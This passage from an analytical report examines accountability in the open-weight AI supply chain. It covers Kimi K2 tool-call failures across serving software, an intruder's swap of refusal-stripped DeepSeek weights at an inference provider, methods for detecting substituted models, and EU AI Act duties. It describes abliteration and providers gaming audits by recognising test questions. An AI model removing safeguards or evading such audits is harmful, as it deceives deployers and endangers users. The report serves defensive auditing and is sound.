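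Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of these models do not justify the risks, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction. This seems the most promising direction for language models, although it would not satisfy Weidmann. None of these arguments does much to justify tools that make sexual images of a named person without consent.

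### What each party can do after release

As with Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleting a listing does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, it restored the previous version for its users. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. They add that ending distribution can still make a model much less accessible, even when copies survive.

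| Party | What it can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Make the next model harder to alter, release it in stages or keep its weights private | Restore the safeguards in copies that others have altered |
| Person who altered the model | Delete the listing and stop publishing new versions | Retrieve copies from people who downloaded it |
| Hosting platform | Remove listings, suspend accounts and block exact copies by their hashes | Delete files from other sites or private computers |
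| Inference provider | Refuse to run the model and check who its customers are | Stop people from running smaller models at home |
| Person with a copy | Delete it | Nothing technical stands in the way, but there may be no wish to |

The last row shows why a recall like those used by car makers would fail. Car owners bring their cars back because they do not want faulty brakes. EleutherAI could have usefully warned Chai about GPT-J, but a person who deliberately chose a model without refusals has no reason to return it. NPR also reports that Weidmann is working to keep his software available if platforms such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

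Hugging Face is accountable for the listings themselves. It has a duty under its own policy, and it can find many of the models by searching for their labels and delete them, but it has used that power too inconsistently. No organisation has the power to act on copies that people have already downloaded, which leaves an accountability gap for those copies.

The trainer therefore has to do most of its work before release. Hadley proposes that trainers first try to remove the safeguards from their own models, publish the results, and reconsider the release if a highly capable model loses its safeguards easily. He knows of no major developer that has published such a test, though OpenAI came close when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks. Casper and colleagues warn that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so trainers can only hope to make removal harder. That could still help if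 removal took skill and money instead of a few minutes.

Inference providers have some control over the largest models. Hadley points out that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too big for home hardware, so most people who want an altered copy would need a company to run it. He thinks these companies should check customers who run stripped models on a large scale. But a provider may itself offer an altered model commercially, and Hadley fears that a provider in a permissive country could make it available to anyone with an account.

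## From trainer to inference provider: Kimi K2's failed tool calls

An inference provider can change how a model behaves without altering its parameters. Kimi K2 is an earlier open-weight model in the series Cursor built on. In a test of 4,000 requests, it made 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot AI's own service, but only 218 when an engineer ran the published model with vLLM, a free program for running language models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the difference to three mismatches between vLLM and Moonshot's files or practices, and to a check that existed only on Moonshot's servers. Nobody reported an injury, but the same faults could cause one in a product that uses a tool call as a safeguard.

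### From a message to a tool call

A language model only produces text. To let it look something up or place an order, the deployer writes ordinary programs, called tools, and sends the model a description of each one along with the customer's message. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that contains the tool's name and inputs. The deployer's app runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example runs its assistant on Kimi K2 and gives it a tool that checks whether medicines are dangerous to take together. If a customer asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, the model should call that tool before it answers.

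An app sends the conversation as a list of messages from the customer, the assistant and the tools, but the model reads a single sequence. A chat template converts the list into that sequence and adds markers that show where each turn begins and whose it is. The trainer uses one set of markers in training and publishes the template with the weights, because the model may respond badly to any other format.

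Serving software, also called an inference engine, loads the weights, applies the template, runs the model and uses a parser to find tool calls in the output. Inference providers can write this software themselves or use a free engine such as vLLM. The developers of vLLM therefore influence the handoff from trainer to provider, although they neither train the model nor sell access to it.

### Three mismatches

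On vLLM, Kimi K2 ended 3,705 responses without calling a tool, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot's service. To find out why, the engineer applied the chat template separately and sent the finished text straight to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault was in how vLLM applied the template.

The template needs a setting called "add_generation_prompt", which adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Moonshot's code accepted this setting through a catch-all for extra options and did not list it by name. vLLM passed on only the settings the code listed, so it dropped this one without an error message. The prompt then ended right after the customer's message, and the model continued with plain text instead of replying as the assistant.

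vLLM's developers had introduced this restriction for security. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, a user of earlier versions could submit a template that consumed so much memory or processing time that the server stopped responding to everyone else. Version 0.11.0 fixed this, and it was the version the engineer tested. Moonshot solved the Kimi problem by listing the setting by name, and the engineer proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard template settings through.

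The next mismatch arose in test conversations that contained earlier tool calls with no accompanying text. vLLM converts all messages to one internal format, which turned the empty text into a list with one empty item. Moonshot had written the template for plain text, so the template copied the list's programming notation, brackets included, into the conversation. Moonshot changed the template to handle both plain text and lists.

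The third mismatch concerned the identifier in each tool call. Kimi's official format looks like "functions.search:2", but on vLLM the model sometimes wrote "search:2". The parser looked for the tool's name after a full stop, so it discarded these otherwise valid calls. The model was probably imitating short identifiers from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that Moonshot's own service had generated such identifiers but renames them before the model reads them. Other providers did not know they had to do the same.

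Most of these parts did what their makers had designed them to do:

| Part | Purpose | Effect in combination |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's restriction on settings | Stop users from overloading the server | Also removed the marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| vLLM's message conversion | Give all messages one internal format | Turned an empty message into a list |
| Moonshot's template | Insert plain text into the conversation | Inserted the list's notation as if a person had typed it |
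| Moonshot's renaming step | Keep identifiers consistent on its own service | Hid the problem from Moonshot |
| vLLM's parser | Read Kimi's official format | Discarded usable calls in a slightly different format |

The parser is the most open to criticism, since its developers could have anticipated small deviations in a model's output, but its rule matched Moonshot's documentation.

### What the repairs achieved

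After the repairs, the engineer measured whether the model called tools at the same points as it did on Moonshot's service. Precision, the share of vLLM's calls that Moonshot's service also made, was 81.96 per cent. Recall, the share of Moonshot's calls that vLLM also made, was 85.24 per cent. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.8196 × 0.8524 / (0.8196 + 0.8524) = 0.8357, or 83.57 per cent

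A perfect score is unrealistic because the model's output is partly random. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the F1 score averaged 84 per cent and fell as low as 82.71 per cent. The repaired version on vLLM therefore matched Moonshot's service about as closely as that service matched itself across repeated runs.

Of 1,325 calls, 318 still failed validation because they named an unavailable tool or did not match the tool's description. The post's table lists the remaining 1,007 as successes, but elsewhere the post gives 971. Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025 also list 1,007, so the two numbers probably come from different runs. By then Moonshot had corrected the short identifiers in the test conversations, so part of the rise in successes from 218 may be due to an easier test.

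The post also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925 per cent, but this measures only how many requests the server completed, 3,997 out of 4,000. The responses in the first run also add up to 3,997. A provider that monitored only the completion rate would have seen no difference between the broken version and the repaired one.

### Safeguards that did not travel with the weights

Some of the remaining invalid calls were to tools that the current request did not offer. For example, the model might call an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot prevents such calls on its own service with a component it calls the "Enforcer". A model writes in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. The Enforcer lets the model choose only tokens that fit one of the tools on offer. This is called constrained decoding.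 MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), which describes a widely used program for it, explains that invalid tokens get a probability of zero.

Moonshot's record of 1,286 calls without a validation error thus came from the model and the Enforcer together. Anyone who downloaded the weights got only the model. Moonshot advised providers to add a similar constraint, but a deployer who chose Kimi K2 for its perfect record could easily have missed that advice.

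The same applies to other safeguards. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) lists "safety wrappers" among the things that can differ between providers of the same open-weight model. If a trainer blocks dangerous requests with a separate filter on its own servers, its safety results are for the model with the filter. A provider that runs the weights alone needs either an equivalent filter or new safety results.

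vLLM has since gained its own form of constrained decoding for tools. Under the usual setting, where the model decides whether to call a tool, vLLM's *Tool Calling* says that the constraint applies only if the request marks at least one tool as "strict" and the parser supports it. The safeguard is therefore available, but a deployer has to know to ask for it.

Even then, the constraint guarantees that a call has a valid form but not that it is correct. The developer Seven-Streams reported tests on a Qwen model in *feat* (2026), a change to vLLM's code that extended the constraint to more models. The share of calls in a valid form rose from 91.3 to 100 per cent, and the share of correct calls rose from 81.6 to 90.8 per cent, so about one call in eleven was still wrong. For the pharmacy, a correctly formatted check of the wrong medicine would be worse than an error message, because nobody would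 notice the mistake.

### A hazard analysis of the pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy example shows how STPA would deal with these faults. The loss is that a medicine injures a customer. One hazard is that the assistant advises on a combination of medicines without a completed interaction check. Another is that the assistant orders a medicine that a pharmacist has put on hold. This hazard involves a second tool, which orders repeat prescriptions and which the app stops offering to the model when a customer's treatment is on hold. Reversing the hazards gives two safety constraints. The assistant must not advise on a combination before the check is complete, and it must not order medicine that is on hold.

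The control structure includes the model, because it decides when to use the tools:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Publishes weights, template and instructions for providers | Complaints and test results, if anyone sends them |
| vLLM's developers | Decide how the engine applies templates and reads tool calls | Fault reports |
| Inference provider | Chooses the engine, its version and its settings | Server errors and customers' complaints |
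| Pharmacy chain | Chooses the tools, writes the instructions and programs the app | The assistant's answers and the tool calls that reach the app |
| Model | Calls the tools and writes the answer | The text that the template produces, including tool results |

Moonshot and the developers of vLLM together determine the text the model receives, but neither can give the other orders or make the provider install a fix.

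The four types of unsafe control action apply to the model's tool calls as follows:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The model does not call the interaction check when a customer asks about combining medicines |
| Provided where it does harm | The model calls the ordering tool while the medicine is on hold |
| Too late or in the wrong order | The model calls the check after it has already given its advice |
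| Stopped too soon | The model checks two of a customer's five medicines and then answers |

The Kimi test provides realistic loss scenarios for the first two types. In one, the provider upgrades vLLM to get the security fix, and the template stops adding the marker for the assistant's turn. The customer asks about ibuprofen, and the model produces plausible text without calling the check. The model's process model comes entirely from the text it receives, which is now wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a similar example, in which vibration in a lander's legs produces a touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer registers the lander as on the ground and disables the thrusters.

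In another scenario, the model does call the check, but with a short identifier, and the parser discards the call, so it never reaches the pharmacy's app. The controller acts correctly, but its action has no effect, like the thermostat that signals a boiler with no fuel.

The scenario for the ordering tool requires two failures. The model must call a tool from earlier in the conversation that is no longer on offer, and the app must still run it. A careful app would reject the call, and the customer would see an error at worst. But if the programmers assumed that the model could only call tools on offer, as on Moonshot's service, they might have left out that check.

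All of these scenarios can last longer without feedback. If the provider monitors only crashes and completed requests, everything looks normal. Bugs that don't cause crashes are common in serving software. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) identified 929 bugs in five engines, including vLLM. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that more than 35 per cent of them caused wrong output, hangs or other symptoms short of a crash.

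Most failed tool calls would not be safety losses. If the assistant cannot look up a shop's opening hours, the customer is inconvenienced and the pharmacy may lose a sale. The same fault becomes a safety problem when the tool is there to prevent an injury, or when an unwanted call does something hard to undo. Moonshot's test treats all tool calls alike, so only the deployer can say which failures would matter most.

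The analysis leads to these requirements:

- Moonshot must publish every step that its own service adds before and after the model runs, including the renaming of identifiers and the Enforcer.
- vLLM must report an error when it drops a setting that a template needs or discards a tool call.
- The inference provider must repeat a tool-call test whenever it changes the model, the template or the engine, and must investigate any large difference from Moonshot's results.
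- The pharmacy's app must reject calls to tools it did not offer, and must withhold advice about combining medicines until it has a result from the interaction check.

The last requirement is the most important, because the pharmacy can meet it in its own code, whatever the other organisations do. It would prevent the injury in each of the scenarios above, although customers would get fewer answers until somebody repaired the underlying fault. It would not catch a call that checked the wrong medicine, so the app should also compare the medicines in the question with those in the call.

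The pharmacy chain has a duty to its customers and the power to add these checks, but it may not know that it needs them. Before the engineer's investigation, Moonshot knew what its service did around the model and vLLM's developers knew which settings they blocked, but neither knew how the two would interact. This left an accountability gap between them. Moonshot helped to close it by correcting the template soon after the engineer reported the faults. EleutherAI could not have done the same for Chai because it had no comparable contact with the company.

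### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot created the K2 Vendor Verifier to compare other companies' services after receiving many complaints about tool calls on them. The results of 15 November 2025 cover twelve outside providers of the September version of Kimi K2. Five made no invalid calls, but at four others more than a quarter of the calls were invalid. Every call on Groq's service was valid, but its F1 score for when to call tools was 69.52 per cent, below the 80 per cent that Moonshot considers acceptable. Nebius made 644 calls, about half as many as Moonshot's service.

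Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside the Kimi K2.6 model in April 2026. The first of its six checks confirms that the provider enforces the correct settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. A provider must pass this check before taking the others. Two checks use images. One is a five-minute test of reading text, and the other has a more varied set of questions. Another check uses competition mathematics problems that require very long answers, which can expose memory faults and compression damage that short tests miss. The fifth check repeats the tool-call test, and the sixth has the model repair real software. Moonshot has not published the code for the sixth. The whole series took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

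Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do, works with the developers of vLLM and two other engines on the causes, and promises to maintain a public table of results. In STPA terms, these measures restore feedback at three points. Providers learn whether their setup works, Moonshot learns how its model behaves on machines it does not control, and deployers can consider accuracy as well as price. Moonshot cannot order a provider to correct anything, but a provider with a poor public score may lose customers.

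For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot and vLLM removed some of the earlier hazards from the design. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a program now builds the model's input directly instead of filling in a text template, and vLLM treats anything a user or tool supplies as ordinary content. vLLM's release-day support for the model also constrained the form of tool calls.

None of the verifier's six checks tests refusals, so a provider could get top marks while running a model that helps with dangerous requests. Template faults could plausibly weaken refusals too, because Guo and colleagues found that the first few words of a reply strongly affect whether a model refuses. Moonshot could add a few hundred harmful requests to the verifier and publish the refusal rate on its own service for comparison. This would add little time to the existing 15 hours.

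A good score is also only limited evidence that a provider runs the model correctly. The tool-call test measures agreement with Moonshot's service, so a provider would gain points for reproducing that service's mistakes. Moonshot corrected the short identifiers in the test, so a provider that doesn't rename them can pass and still fail in real conversations that contain them. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) warns that a provider could recognise a fixed set of test questions, and Moonshot has published half of the tool-call set. A dishonest provider could then take special care with only those questions. Detecting a secretly substituted model requires statistical tests designed for that purpose.

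### Different scores for gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models had similar problems in August 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics competition 32 times on each of several providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports median scores of 93.3 per cent at six providers, 80 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7 per cent at CompactifAI.

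CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its low score probably reflects a deliberate trade of accuracy for cost. Azure's low score came from a mistake. A Microsoft engineer explained that the company had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting. Artificial Analysis had requested high effort, but every request ran at medium. As with Kimi K2, the software silently dropped a setting and returned weaker answers instead of an error.

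Microsoft corrected the fault within days, and by 20 August Azure had reached 93.3 per cent. Groq had also improved, from 86.7 to 93.3 per cent, while Amazon's score fell from 83.3 to 80 per cent. The quick repairs suggest that a public comparison can lead providers to fix faults even when the trainer doesn't organise it. But a mathematics score measures quality, and a deployer can't infer from it whether a provider has kept a model's safeguards.

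OpenAI had foreseen some of the difficulties. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), published four days before Willison's article, warns providers that the models need a particular conversation format. The models may also call tools partway through their reasoning, so a provider has to return that reasoning to the app, and the app has to send it back with the tool's result. The guide includes a test of tool calls, which Kundel describes as a smoke test (a quick check for major faults). For more certainty, it recommends longer tests in mathematics, science and health. Like Moonshot's checks, these tests do not cover refusals.

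Li and colleagues conclude from such differences that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is buying. They describe a hosted model by eight properties, including the provider, exact version, maximum conversation length and time of measurement. Their data are from late 2025 and come from one service that routes requests among providers, so they do not represent the whole market. But the time of measurement clearly belongs on the list, because a pharmacy that tested its assistant on Azure in early August 2025 would have had a different service by the end of the month, under the same name and with the same weights.

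## From inference provider to deployer: a model replaced behind the same name

The changes to Azure's service did not alter the weights of gpt-oss. In November 2026, an intruder did replace the weights of an open-weight model on machines at Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and runs models for others. The replacement was a copy of the model that almost never refused a request. Customers who asked for the original by name could get answers from the copy.

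### Fifty-three hours in November

The model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek had released in September. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the replacement lasted about 53 hours, from 01:24 UTC on Sunday 8 November to 06:35 on Tuesday 10 November. Someone had already published a copy of the model with its refusals removed, one of thousands of such copies available for download, so the intruder did not need to remove them. The chat template and serving settings stayed the same.

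Prime Intellect tested the altered weights on three public collections of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 98 of 100 requests to 1 in JailbreakBench, from 304 of 313 to 2 in StrongREJECT, and from 198 of 240 to 0 in HarmBench. The altered weights performed as well as the originals on difficult science questions and on customer-service tasks with tools, so a deployer that watched only for errors and poor answers would have had little chance of noticing the change.

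Prime Intellect examined the disks and memory of every machine involved, along with records of the intruder's sessions. It found no evidence that the intruder recorded customers' messages or the model's answers, or reached any other model or any customer credentials. The company does not log requests, which protects customers' privacy but means that only customers that kept their own records can check what the altered model wrote.

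The public notice came on 19 November, nine days after the replacement ended. Prime Intellect says it contacted every affected customer and advised those who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs. It does not say when it sent those messages, how it discovered the replacement, how many customers were affected or what share of requests reached the altered copy. The notice is tagged to keep it out of search results, so people who use a customer's product are unlikely to come across it. The investigation was still open on 22 November, and no later findings appear to have followed. No report of harm has emerged.

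### How five questions could have exposed the replacement

A deployer could have noticed the replacement by sending requests that the model should refuse. Suppose the pharmacy chain sends five requests like those in JailbreakBench, of which the intact model refused 98 per cent and the altered one 1 per cent. If the results are independent, the probability that the intact model refuses all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, and the probability that the altered model refuses none is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent.

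The intact model still answers at least one of the five in about 10 per cent of tests. If the pharmacy tested every hour and raised an alarm after a single answer, it would get a false alarm about every ten hours. If it required two answers in the same test, it would get a false alarm about every eleven days and still catch a complete replacement almost every time.

Detection is harder if only some requests reach the altered copy. That may have happened here, because the intruder replaced one deployment and a provider can run several behind the same name. If s is the share of requests that go to the altered copy, the probability that any one request meets a refusal is

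r = 0.98(1 − s) + 0.01s = 0.98 − 0.97s

and the probability of five refusals is r⁵. The table also includes a longer test of 100 requests, with an alarm after seven answers, which gives the same rate of false alarms as two answers out of five.

| Share of requests reaching the altered copy | Model refuses all five | Alarm: two or more of five answered | Alarm: seven or more of 100 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
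| None | 90.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 53.7% | 10.8% | 95.6% |
| 25% | 21.8% | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 81.9% | over 99.9% |
| All | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If a tenth of the requests were diverted, a pharmacy that sent five questions an hour would wait about nine hours on average for an alarm. A single test of 100 questions would probably find the problem.

These figures assume that the provider sends each request to a machine at random. If it keeps sending the same customer to the same machine, one customer's tests could all reach the intact model while another customer got only altered answers. Even the intact model refused only 82.5 per cent of the HarmBench requests, so it would refuse five such requests in a row only about 38 per cent of the time. A deployer should therefore test with requests that the model has refused repeatedly before.

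The deployer also has to test often enough to catch a brief replacement. This one lasted 53 hours, just under a third of a week, so a deployer that tested once a week would probably have missed it.

### Replacements without an intruder

Providers also change which model a name refers to. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that from the 14th it would answer all requests for V4 Pro, a larger model, with V4.1 Flash and charge the lower price. It cited tests in which V4.1 Flash did better on performance, cost, speed and total runtime. An app set to use "deepseek-v4-pro" would have kept working, with no error message to alert its maker to the change.

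DeepSeek cancelled the plan before it took effect. On 11 September it said it would keep V4 Pro available because users wanted it, as IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026) reports. Customers could object because DeepSeek had told them in advance. Some had good reason to, since V4 Pro scored 42.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 36.8 for V4.1 Flash, according to DeepSeek's own figures in Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). V4.1 Flash was ahead on most programming tests. These scores don't measure whether the two models refuse the same requests, so a deployer would have had to test that itself.

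DeepSeek retired the older V4 Flash in September, but the name "deepseek-v4-flash" still works and now leads to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture and about twice as many parameters. That name had already switched to a newer version on 31 July, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). A deployer's records could therefore show the same name all year, even though it referred to several models.

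On 17 October, DeepSeek updated the weights of V4.1 Flash. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* (杨, 2026) reports that customers kept using the name "deepseek-flash" at the same price. People who run the model themselves can choose between the September and October weights, which have separate names on Hugging Face. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* recommends the October weights but suggests the September ones for reproducing earlier results.

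When a model name always points to the latest version, customers get improvements without changing their programs, and the provider does not have to keep every old model on expensive hardware. But a deployer that has tested a model for a sensitive use needs to know when to test again. Providers could also offer a dated name for each version and announce well in advance when they will retire that version.

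On a hosting platform, a name can pass to a different owner. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that abandoned account names on Hugging Face could be reused. If someone registers one and publishes a model at the old address, a program that fetches the model by name may download the new owner's files. A company that downloads models can protect itself by recording the hash of the files it tested and rejecting any others, but a customer that rents a model cannot do this.

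### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Customers who cannot inspect the weights can still compare the service's answers with those of a copy they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each because the output is partly random, and calculates a distance:

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

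Here a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, b and b′ are two answers from the service, and E stands for the average. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The first two terms measure how much each model's answers agree with one another, and the last measures how much one model's answers agree with the other's. If both models are the same, D is zero apart from chance variation.

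Suppose the tester compares only the first word of each response, which is "Sorry" when a model refuses and "Sure" when it answers. With the JailbreakBench rates, two responses from the intact model begin with the same word with probability 0.961, and two from the altered model do so with probability 0.980. For one response from each model, the probability is 0.030. The distance is therefore 0.961 + 0.980 − 2 × 0.030 = 1.88, close to the maximum of 2. But if the tester asks only harmless questions and both models always begin with "Sure", the distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0.

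To test whether the distance could be due to chance, the tester can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95 per cent of the recalculated ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. Gao and colleagues then used it to audit 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each audit. Eleven services gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights. At an error rate of 5 per cent, chance would account for only one or two.

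The result is more than two years old, and it did not establish that 11 services were cheating. A provider may compress a model to save money, add a watermark or make a serving error. But some services were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

A tester can also cause a false alarm by comparing the two models under different settings. For V4.1 Flash, "high" reasoning effort means 75 out of 100 on DeepSeek's own service but 50 in vLLM. Someone who chose "high" in both places could get different results from identical weights.

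Gao and colleagues could also detect fine-tuning on program code when the prompts were about other subjects. Harmless questions might therefore be enough to detect an abliterated model, but people who make such models try to change the refusals and little else, so questions that the original model refuses are a more reliable test.

### Providers that hide a substitution

A dishonest provider can make a substitution harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considered providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model, or that recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model. It found that tests based only on text often fail. For example, Gao and colleagues' test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, even when every answer came from the compressed version.

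Asking a model what it is does not help much either. A hidden instruction can often make it give another model's name, and its answers about its own size or whether someone has compressed it are rarely reliable. An abliterated copy of V4.1 Flash would presumably give the same name as the original.

The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are stronger evidence, but customers cannot always get them. Four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025 did not supply them.

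*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is harder to recognise. The tester sends each ordinary question once to the service and many times to a trusted copy of the model. The tester then uses the trusted copy's probabilities to score how predictable each answer is, and ranks the service's answer among the trusted copy's answers. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If it runs a different model, its answers tend to cluster in parts of the ranking.

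This method did better than Gao and colleagues' test when only some answers came from a substitute, and also worked on models with hidden instructions to ignore their safeguards. Its main drawback is that the tester must run the trusted copy. V4.1 Flash takes up about 510 gigabytes and in practice needs a server with eight graphics processors, according to Yotta Labs. A company that rents the model to avoid buying such a server is unlikely to get one for testing, but an independent organisation could run the test for many customers.

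Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, describes a much cheaper method. When asked to pick something at random, language models give some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Repeated answers to a request such as "name a random number between 1 and 100" therefore form a kind of fingerprint. In July 2026 Bruckner collected fingerprints of 165 models, using ten such tasks in four languages, for a total of $34.44. The full set of questions had an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent, meaning that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. With only about 120 questions, the equal error rate was 10.6 per cent.

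Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. Ten pairs differed by more than is normal for a single model under this method. These differences warrant investigation, though serving errors could explain some of them.

The method would be a poor choice for a case like Prime Intellect's, where the intruder's copy differed from the original mainly in its refusals. Bruckner left refusals out of the fingerprint so that changes to a model's safeguards would not affect it, which makes sense for finding a cheap substitute. Somebody would have to test whether abliteration also changes the numbers a model tends to pick.

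Hardware attestation would give customers evidence of which model files the provider has loaded. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of what it has loaded. If the statement includes a hash of the weights, the customer's software can compare it with a hash of the trainer's published files. This would expose a replacement even if the new model gave the same answer to every test question.

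Cai and colleagues consider this approach promising, but it depends on providers installing suitable hardware and accepting some loss of speed. Purely mathematical proofs that a provider ran the right model are still too slow for large models. With attestation, the customer would also need a current list of approved hashes. Without one, DeepSeek's October update would have looked like an attack. Like a signature, attestation does not show that the weights are safe.

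### What a name tells the deployer

The name "deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash" in practice refers to whatever the provider's machines are running at the time, though a deployer using it naturally believes that it identifies a model. The fuller description that Li and colleagues recommend, which includes details such as the provider and exact version, would also have been out of date, because Prime Intellect itself would have given the usual details during the replacement.

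In STPA terms, the deployer's process model was wrong, and its usual feedback didn't reveal the error. A deployer that depended on refusals therefore took an unsafe control action by leaving its product running instead of switching it off or adding a filter.

Prime Intellect had the main duty to check the model, because it sold access under that name, controlled the machines and could restore the original. It could have checked by regularly comparing the hashes of its files with those DeepSeek published, preferably from a separate system that an intruder on the same machines could not alter. The company has not said whether it did this before November. DeepSeek could neither see what Prime Intellect's machines were running nor correct it. The replacement looks more like a security failure at one company than an accountability gap.

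It is less obvious how much the deployer should have done. Customers pay an inference provider so they do not have to look after the model themselves, and it would be wasteful for thousands of them to run a test the provider could run once. But a customer's test runs outside the provider's systems, while the provider's own checks may fail along with the systems they are meant to protect.

The customer also knows better than the provider what the product depends on. Prime Intellect left customers to decide whether they had relied on the model's refusals, and some may never have thought about it. The pharmacy chain did rely on them, so it would need to find every conversation from those 53 hours and contact anyone who had received dangerous advice, which it could do only if it had kept the conversations.

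For a product like this, a short refusal test every hour would cost very little. The pharmacy should also run its own filter on the answers, on machines outside the inference provider's control. The filter would sometimes block harmless advice, but it would have kept working throughout the replacement, even if nobody at the pharmacy or Prime Intellect had noticed the problem.

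## What the law asks of each organisation

In many of the cases so far, an organisation's duty to prevent harm came from its own promises, such as a content policy or a public commitment. The European Union's AI Act now imposes some duties by law, including on companies outside the EU that supply its market. The Act sets out what organisations must do before anything goes wrong, and product liability law in Europe and the United States determines who pays if harm occurs.

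In the Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A trainer is therefore usually a model provider. The pharmacy chain is the deployer in its supply chain, but it is probably also the provider of its assistant, because it had the assistant built and offers it under its own name. An inference provider that only runs other companies' models is not necessarily a provider in this sense.

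### What applies in December 2026

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules and added a ban.

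| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on certain systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
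| High-risk rules for safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed rules include Article 25, which determines who is responsible when one company alters another's system. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will generally have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, was still drafting guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

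### What a trainer must pass on

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that build the model into their own AI systems.

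The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents of this documentation, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the formats it accepts, the tools needed to integrate it, the type and origin of its training data and, where relevant, how it interacts with outside software. If this duty applied to Kimi K2, Moonshot would arguably have had to tell inference providers' customers about the "Enforcer" and the renaming of identifiers, both of which existed only on Moonshot's own servers.

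The list does not include safety test results. A provider must help recipients understand the model's capabilities and limitations, which could include unreliable refusals. But the pharmacy chain might receive every item on the list and still not know how often the model refuses to recommend a dangerous dose.

The duty also leaves out many people and companies downstream. It benefits companies that integrate a model into an AI system, so it would not help a payroll company that only uses Composer 2 to write ordinary software. It also does not clearly benefit an individual who fine-tunes a model and publishes the result without building a system around it.

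Trainers must also publish a summary of their training content. If this rule had existed when LAION-5B came out, people could have found out more easily which models used the dataset. The summaries would not have revealed the abuse images, because the trainers had not looked for them.

### The exemption for open models

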